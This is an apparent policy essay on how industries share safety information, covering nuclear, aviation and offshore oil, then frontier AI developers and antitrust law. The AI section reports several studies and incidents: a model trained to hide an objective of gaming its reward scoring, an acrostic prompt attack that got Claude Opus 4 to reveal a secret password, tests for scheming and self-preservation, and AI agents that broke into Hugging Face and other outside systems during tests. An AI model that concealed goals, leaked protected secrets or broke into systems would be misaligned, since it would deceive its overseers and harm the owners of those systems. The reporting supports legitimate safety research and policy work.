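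Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the industry's aims differently in a 1972 internal memorandum. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a single strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The passage, which SourceWatch quotes from a federal court's opinion, lists encouraging scientific research as part of that strategy. In its racketeering case against the companies, the Department of Justice (2003) treated the research committee as the start of their joint enterprise. The court ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

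The committee had many of the features of a good sharing scheme, including joint funding and outside advisers. But the companies benefited while the question stayed open, so they had little reason to want a clear answer.

### Why the terms matter more than the price

Sharing is not always necessary for safety. People who buy a SawStop get the brake even though the company keeps its patents, and if the Justice Department was right, competition from outsiders brought exhaust controls to American cars sooner than cooperation among the carmakers would have. Sharing also does not guarantee safety, because the carmakers could exchange all their designs and still agree not to install the devices.

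Volvo gave competitors free use of a belt design it had already finished. The carmakers shared their patents for free too, but they promised one another inventions they had not yet made, which is more likely to discourage research. They also needed each other's permission to act. Under the 1955 agreement, a carmaker with a working device had to wait until its slowest competitor was ready. By contrast, a platform that gets PhotoDNA can start scanning without asking Microsoft's other licensees, and an airline that learns of a dangerous approach from the shared data can retrain its pilots at once.

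## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures?

The carmakers' pollution agreement went wrong partly because no firm could act without the others' consent, but it also differed from the successes in other ways. The table compares seven cases on seven conditions that might help sharing succeed. "Low commercial value" means a firm gives up little competitive advantage by sharing the item. "Legal protection" means a firm or employee who admits a problem, or a firm that adopts a shared tool, has some protection from lawsuits and punishment. The marks are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

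| Condition | Volvo's belt | Nuclear operators | Airlines | PhotoDNA | Responsible Care | SawStop | Carmakers' 1955 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spillover harm | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Low commercial value | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Few, similar firms | Partial | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
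| Neutral intermediary | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Backstop | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Legal protection | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Measurable results | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| **Outcome** | Success | Success | Success | Success | Mixed | Not shared | Shared, allegedly to delay |

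Low commercial value is the only condition fully present in all four successes, but it was also present in two failures, Responsible Care and the carmakers' agreement. In the carmakers' case, hardly any buyer in 1955 would have paid extra for a cleaner exhaust. Low commercial value seems to affect whether firms share at all much more than whether the sharing improves safety.

A neutral intermediary is the condition that best distinguishes the lasting exchanges from the rest. Nuclear operators, airlines and online platforms all have to keep supplying new information, and they share it through a body they trust. Responsible Care had only a trade association, which also lobbied for its members. Volvo did not need an intermediary because it shared a finished design, which competitors could copy from the patent without telling Volvo anything about themselves.

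All four successes had at least a partial backstop, but so did Responsible Care and the carmakers. The main difference is that the successes had stronger backstops. A nuclear plant that ignores its peers risks closure by the regulator, whereas a chemical company could ignore much of Responsible Care for years without consequence.

Industries with few, similar firms appear among the failures as often as among the successes. A small group is easy to organise, whether its members want to improve safety or, like the tobacco companies, to hold it back. Measurable results do not distinguish the successes from the failures either. Good public data let researchers discover that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but did not make its members reduce it.

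### The plan to copy INPO offshore

The offshore oil industry is a better test, because it tried to copy one of the successes. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The accident killed 11 workers and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) urged the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, to work alongside a stronger regulator.

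The commission's main argument was that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. After the spill, the government halted drilling by other companies, and according to early reports, insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50%. The industry also had plenty to learn. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

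The commission thought that the industry could easily afford an institute, and that regulators would never match the industry's expertise because oil companies paid better. The government also had unusual power to make companies join, because it owns the oil under federal waters and could make membership a condition of drilling there.

But the commission also saw several obstacles:

- **Differing technology.** American nuclear plants used a small number of known designs at fixed sites. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, pointed out that oil companies kept moving to new places and introducing new equipment.
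- **A fragmented industry.** Offshore companies ranged from global giants to small independents.
- **Trade secrets.** Michael Bromwich, who headed the offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want competitors' inspectors to see confidential technology.
- **Antitrust law.** Executives would need assurance that nobody could use their joint safety work as evidence of an illegal agreement.

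Tillerson also told the commission that "safety is not proprietary" and that ExxonMobil shared its best practices. He and Bromwich could both be right, since a company can explain how it investigates accidents without showing anyone its drilling equipment. It is harder to keep that equipment private during an inspection on board.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, considered competition important, though it was not on the commission's list. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he explained why other industries had trouble copying INPO. Utilities were regional and competed less, ran essentially identical technology, and had no secrets to protect from one another. They had also been through a single crisis that changed the whole industry.

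Some of these advantages may have been results of INPO as much as causes of it. The commission noted that nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island, citing Rees's description of each one behaving like an "island unto itself". So fragmentation alone did not make the plan fail, although 26 utilities were much easier to bring together than the offshore industry. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf.

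### How the Center for Offshore Safety differs from INPO

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) within the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that lobbies for oil companies, although the commission had specifically advised against this. API had spent years resisting a rule that would have required companies to have a full safety management system, and one industry representative said API's safety standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator". COS is, however, on API's technical side, separate from the lobbyists, and it saves money by sharing API's administration.

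COS membership is voluntary. According to the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, only companies that operated in deep water could be full members at first, and in May 2016 it had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers. The National Academies recommended making COS independent and membership compulsory. COS has instead become cheaper to join. Winter reported in *Safety first, safety always* (2022) that API members with an interest in American waters no longer paid extra and that other companies paid $5,000 a year. By then, members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore.

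The companies that don't join may need the help most. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog whose author worked in the federal offshore programme, notes that COS's report for 2024 did not cover Cox, the operator with by far the most safety violations that year. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member either.

INPO also puts much more pressure on its members than COS does. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot. An owner that left INPO would have to show the utilities' insurer that it had equally good oversight. COS accredits independent firms to audit offshore operators' safety management systems. Operators must then send the regulator a plan to correct any shortcomings, but federal rules do not require the plan to address the root causes.

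COS shares more freely than INPO with companies outside its membership. Members submit accounts of accidents and near misses, and COS publishes anonymous one-page summaries that anyone can download. Its former director, Charlie Williams, said in the Oil & Gas Journal article *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that companies outside COS had always had free access to its audit documents. But companies can easily ignore the summaries, whereas INPO checks whether plants have acted on its reports.

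Oil companies found it easier to share equipment, which does not require them to admit mistakes or let competitors inspect their rigs. In July 2010, four of the five largest committed $1 billion to a non-profit company that would keep machinery ready to contain the next deepwater blowout. All operators in the Gulf could join, and non-members could pay for its services. The sharing was not free, but it shows that fragmentation did not prevent all cooperation.

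### Did it make drilling safer?

Offshore work has become safer by the usual measure, the rate of injuries that keep people off work or force a change in their duties. *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025), by the federal safety regulator, BSEE, gives a rate of 0.45 per 200,000 hours worked in 2010. The counts in BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) imply a rate of 0.22 in 2025. Most of the decline had happened by 2015, the year COS opened membership to companies outside deep water, when the rate was 0.27.

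Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. BP said in its 2009 review that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999, and the Deepwater Horizon exploded the next year. Losses of well control, the type of failure behind that explosion, are more relevant. From 2021 to 2023 they happened at more than three times the 2010 rate, and in 2024 there were none. The higher rate amounts to only four or five events a year, so chance could explain much of the change.

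Russell Holmes, COS's director, credits its incident summaries with measurable results. He says members had no deaths in 2023 and 51% fewer lifting incidents than in 2020. But BSEE recorded no work-related deaths anywhere offshore in 2023, so members did no better than other companies on that measure. The fall in lifting incidents looks larger because it is measured from 2020, when the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) describes the rate as a peak. Holmes also reports that members had no serious well control incidents in 2023, when BSEE recorded five losses of well control across the industry. This is better evidence for COS, unless the two counts define an incident differently.

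By the blog's count, COS's own data include only 3 of the 12 work-related deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024. Five of the nine missing deaths happened in 2022 at facilities run by non-members, but the missing death from 2024 happened during work for a member.

In *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the National Academies called the trends in COS's data mixed and the industry's data too immature for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. One committee member had run COS until 2020 and still consulted for it, a conflict of interest that the National Academies disclosed. Any resulting bias probably favoured COS, which makes the lukewarm assessment more believable.

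### A second copy, without the airlines' legal protection

The offshore industry also has an incident data pool, SafeOCS, modelled on the system pilots use to report to NASA. The regulator funds it, and companies responsible for 92% of offshore production contribute data voluntarily. But the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found that workers rarely send it reports themselves, whereas the aviation system receives roughly 100,000 a year.

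SafeOCS can hide a worker's name, but unlike the aviation system, it cannot protect someone whose own mistake contributed to the incident. Aviation employs far more people, so the two systems' totals are not directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that legal protection matters most when individuals have to report their own mistakes. The oil companies contributed without the legal assurances that airlines have, although most smaller operators and contractors do not take part.

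The regulatory backstop for offshore drilling is also changing. After the spill, the government separated the officials who police safety from those who lease the seabed, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. On 10 July 2026, the Interior Department put them back in one agency with its order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. In the order, the department argues that companies' failures caused the disaster, not the structure of the old agency, and it keeps all the existing safety rules. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses key reforms.

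### What so few cases can rule out

If each condition were simply present or absent, the seven in the table could combine in 128 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The cases are also well known because something dramatic happened in them, whereas a data pool that quietly closed after two years would be much harder to find.

Several conditions usually changed at once, too. Between 2010 and 2016, the offshore industry got a new regulator, compulsory safety management systems and stricter rules for wells, as well as COS. The National Academies concluded that these and other reforms had together reduced risk, but could not say how much each had contributed. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. A neutral intermediary may help firms trust one another, or firms may create one because they already trust one another.

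A single counterexample can disprove that a condition is always sufficient or always necessary, if the case is classified correctly. A shared reputation is not sufficient by itself. Chemical companies had one after Bhopal, yet those that joined Responsible Care did not cut pollution any faster, and many offshore companies stayed out of COS even after one firm's accident had stopped drilling for others. Spillover harm is not necessary, since Volvo had almost none. Firms also don't need to be few or alike, since PhotoDNA spread among hundreds of very different organisations.

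Low commercial value, a neutral intermediary and a strong backstop may together be enough for sharing to succeed. Nuclear operators and airlines had all three, and none of the failures had all three. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and airlines still had all three when a jet and a helicopter collided near Washington in 2025.

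## What do frontier AI developers already share with one another?

Frontier AI developers already share some of each of the five kinds of safety work that firms in other industries have shared. Competitors can freely use whatever a developer publishes. But developers exchange the details of attacks on their models only within a small group, and nearly everything the public knows about that exchange comes from the group.

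| Kind of sharing | What AI developers share | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Some methods for aligning and auditing models | Anyone |
| Operating experience | Accounts of tests that went wrong | Anyone |
| Incident data | Collections of successful attacks on models | Six companies |
| Management practices | Guides to managing risk | Mostly anyone |
| Detection tools | Some programs that flag harmful content | Anyone |

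### Methods and tools that anyone can use

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. When a developer publishes an alignment technique, or a way to check whether one worked, it makes that work available to every competitor.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes how Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in the automated scoring used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

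That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica of the flawed model and its datasets so that others could try their own auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They didn't release the original, probably because that would have exposed one of Anthropic's commercial models. The replica let competitors use the test without access to that commercial model.

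Developers have also released software. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source program from October 2025, uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations and a third to score the results. In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that judges whether content breaks a policy written by the user. Anyone can download and run it. Unlike PhotoDNA, it can assess new content.

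These releases mostly help developers find problems. A competitor is not obliged to look for hidden objectives in its own model, and if it finds one, it still has to remove it.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, gives developers a private channel for sharing safety information that is too dangerous to publish. For example, publishing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) helps attackers as well as other developers. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

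All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison the data used to train it.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. Members can share technical signs of an attack and information about who may be behind it.
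- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category is probably the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that warns others about a new capability also reveals how far its research has advanced. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use it to improve its defences, design tests or create training examples that correct a known weakness. The nuclear operators' institute and the airlines' data pool have similar rules against commercial use. But these rules may be harder to enforce in AI, because a researcher who learns what a competitor's model can do cannot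 easily forget it when planning their own company's next model.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers, and was still working on this in May.

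### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum said in May 2026 that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but did not describe any. It has not said how many jailbreaks members shared, which companies supplied them or how many the recipients fixed. It is reasonable to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but that does not justify withholding the totals. The Tech Coalition publishes such totals for Lantern without naming the suspects.

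Outsiders also cannot tell whether some members free-ride. In its public descriptions of the agreement, the Forum mentions no minimum contribution or audit, whereas airlines must keep contributing data to stay in their pool. With only six members, the others would probably notice a company that never contributed, but they might have no way to make it share.

The Forum also funds safety research. Its executive director told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This sum is easier to verify than the value of the private exchange, but it pays for new research and does not show how much the members tell each other.

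### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The two companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same public interface as paying customers.

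OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model puts its built-in and developer's rules above a user's requests | Generally well, and slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a user can get past the safeguards | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, but were often wrong when they did answer |
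| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or secretly works against them | Sonnet 4 was among the best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

In one test of the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI tried to trick models into revealing a password in the developer's hidden instructions, which told them to keep it secret. For instance, it asked for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the basic version. In a different example, Opus 4 identified the attack in its written reasoning but still revealed the password.

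Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and some of them gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

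These results do not show which company's models were safer overall. Each company knew its own models much better than its competitor's, and some of OpenAI's tests favoured Claude. In one of these tests, testers had developed the prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular models, then reused them on other models, which might have had different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the automated grader made enough mistakes to change the result. After OpenAI accounted for those mistakes, Claude did about as well as o3.

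OpenAI seems to have learned only a modest amount from Anthropic's tests. It said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, though it valued some unfamiliar scenarios, including tests about whistleblowing. But even confirmation from a competitor is useful, because a company's own tests may miss its blind spots. OpenAI also found that shared testing software would make future exercises easier.

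The companies remained competitors throughout. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month they published the results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools because programmers had allegedly breached its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Testing a competitor's finished product therefore required much less trust than the nuclear operators' inspections of one another's plants.

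An outside assessor has since come closer to that kind of inspection. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use within their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Developers may accept this more readily than an inspection by competitors, because they can show METR confidential material without showing it to one another.

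### When models broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its findings.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

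A competitor could learn from these incidents to check that a model under test cannot reach real systems. OpenAI or Anthropic can share that lesson without revealing how it trains its models.

But these disclosures are weak evidence that developers would also share near misses. Once a model has broken into somebody else's computers, the victim may discover the attack and make it public. A developer that notices the danger before a test begins can keep quiet much more easily, even though its competitors could learn the same lesson from it.

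The published accounts also lack the follow-up that INPO's inspection teams provide, so an AI developer can read about a competitor's accident and change nothing. It's unclear whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of these break-ins, because companies may have disclosed them long after they happened.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new duties to report to regulators, and suggests that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory ones. Aviation history supports this argument, since pilots reported more freely once they had some protection from punishment. However, the new duties would fall on the Forum's members, so they also have a selfish reason to want those duties kept narrow.

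### The talks about a common standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited the airline industry as a precedent and said the companies did not need an exemption from antitrust law. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

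Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They based it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

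The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李, adds that the body would work out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The companies had not decided whether the body should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

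Most of this is self-regulation rather than free sharing, since a common rule for testing models does not give any developer a competitor's safety technique. The standard for incident reports could do more to help developers learn from one another, because they can pool records only if they describe events in the same way. Investigators of the 2025 midair collision near Washington had trouble partly because there was no standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft.

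Stan reports that the plan also had not set out what powers the body would have over a company that ignored its standards. Some people in the industry worry that the plan could make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to enter the market. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

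### What developers hold back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of withholding. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

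METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Because the range is so wide, the missing evidence matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check the conclusion.

Anthropic also shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report with the evaluator METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier version of the report, from February, had five passages that the public could not read, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

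These redactions mainly covered information about how quickly Anthropic could improve its models, which would be valuable to any competitor. They do not show that the company was hiding a method for making models safer. But the information can also matter for safety, because governments and other developers need to know how fast dangerous capabilities may arrive. A developer cannot always warn them without also revealing something about the research behind the warning.

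Withholding also varies between assessments. In its report covering February and March 2026, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR can tell readers when a redaction affects its findings, so a company can't quietly remove inconvenient evidence, but readers still have to trust METR's description of what is missing.

There is much less public evidence about unpublished safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly, so developers keep some safety work private for security reasons. They may also hold back alignment techniques that give them a commercial advantage, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. The many papers developers have published don't show what proportion of their safety methods they share.

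### Which companies are outside these arrangements?

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in the most exchanges, and several important developers in almost none.

| Developer | Forum's 2025 agreement | 2025 mutual tests | METR's early 2026 assessment | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
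| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Not among the founders |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Not among the founders |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | No | Not among the founders |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | No | No | No | Not among the founders |

Elon Musk, whose AI company is SpaceXAI, embraced Amodei's call for restraint, and a lawsuit in September 2026 accused SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But publicly agreeing that AI should slow down differs from exchanging jailbreaks or letting a competitor test one's models.

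Meta belongs to the Forum, but 李 reports that the new standards body was not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round. Its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the earlier plan for a body backed by the White House.

Nvidia has organised a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to develop defensive AI tools that anyone can use. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) reports that it started in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, with more than 30 companies but without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM and Dell among the alliance's members. Microsoft also belongs to the Forum, so it could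 carry some lessons between the two groups, but only as far as the Forum's confidentiality rules allow.

Chinese developers are in a more difficult position because American companies regard some of them as a threat. Meserole warned Congress about "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. He said this can transfer the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards, and noted that DeepSeek had been accused of doing it. The Forum has not named any Chinese company it might include in its planned pilot. For now, Chinese developers can learn from American safety work mainly through what American companies publish.

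## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from sharing safety work?

Antitrust law hardly restricts what AI developers publish. It restricts private exchanges of information between competitors more, and agreements to hold something back most of all. Leading developers have suggested for years that the law keeps them from cooperating on safety. That is a good explanation for why they have not signed an agreement to slow down, but not for why a company would keep a safety technique to itself.

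### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made the agreement. The competitors cannot defend it by showing that it did some good, and the Justice Department can prosecute them criminally.

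Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them offer a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs it. Defendants win most of these cases, but the cases are slow and expensive.

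### Publishing, exchanging and slowing down

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade covers only agreements, so it doesn't stop a developer from publishing an alignment technique on its own. Two developers can also publish joint research at little antitrust risk, because it gives their competitors more to work with. They would risk violating the Act if they also promised not to use a technique without each other's consent, as the American carmakers did with pollution controls.

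A court would normally judge an exchange of threat information under the rule of reason, and the result would depend on what the companies exchanged. Competitors who know each other's prices or plans may stop competing, but a description of a jailbreak reveals neither. In 2000 the Justice Department said it would not challenge a plan by electricity companies to exchange information about computer attacks. A warning about a dangerous new capability is riskier, because it may reveal a developer's plans. Acting together on the information is riskier still. If developers agreed to cut off a suspicious customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott.

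An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk of the three because it resembles a limit on output, which courts may condemn outright. Customers could also sue the companies for three times their losses.

Suppose developers with ten million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, agree to hold back better models for six months, and a court decides that this made the subscriptions worth 5% less. The subscribers paid $1.2 billion over that time, so they lost $60 million and could collect three times that, or $180 million. Subscribers would probably lose nothing if the same companies exchanged jailbreaks. The legal part of c in the decision rule is therefore large for a joint delay and small for an exchange of threat information.

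Subscribers have already sued over the alleged slowdown agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent paying customers nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. They cite, among other evidence, that the heads of the other three developers publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. This looks like weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can endorse an idea in public without promising one another to carry it out.

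### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The engineers' society argued that price competition would tempt its members to cut corners and build dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that, under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. It said an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous must make that argument to Congress.

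Developers who agreed to slow down would have to argue that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe, which is much the same argument the engineers made. They would do better to argue that their agreement improved competition. For example, a common safety test might help customers compare models, and a small developer could use it to win business from a large one. The 1978 decision leaves room for that defence, but the defence fits a shared test much better than a shared delay.

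Courts have good reason to be wary of safety arguments. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and other steel firms had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members recruited to vote against approving plastic conduit.

### Withdrawn guidance and an exemption for cyber threats

In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew the 2000 federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2023 they had already withdrawn older statements on health care, which described a "safety zone" for exchanging information that companies in other industries also relied on. The agencies have asked for public comments on new collaboration guidelines but had not issued them by August 2026, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security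 Collaboration*, a Just Security article by the lawyers Schnabel and Crane.

The withdrawals did not make any exchange illegal, because guidelines only describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law. But the withdrawals left companies' lawyers with less to rely on when deciding whether to approve an exchange. A company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" saying whether it would challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is too slow for responding to a newly discovered attack.

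Companies also worried that sharing information about computer attacks could break antitrust law. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing of such information. Many companies were still nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act exempts private organisations from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. It would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a model, but it might not cover a warning that a model deceives its testers.

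The exemption has also become less dependable. The 2015 law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, including one that ran until 30 September 2026. A draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, but Roll Call reported that political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal.

### The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a companion bill in the House. The act would create two antitrust exemptions for AI.

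The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about serious AI risks. These include theft by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and people losing the ability to monitor or shut down an AI system. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so a developer could lend a competitor a tool for detecting deception and the engineers who built it.

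The second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why several companies had postponed their models at the same time.

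Companies that used either exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they did had another purpose. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall. The bill states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets. It does not state this for the exemption for joint delays, but companies that delayed a model to keep prices up would fail the purpose test.

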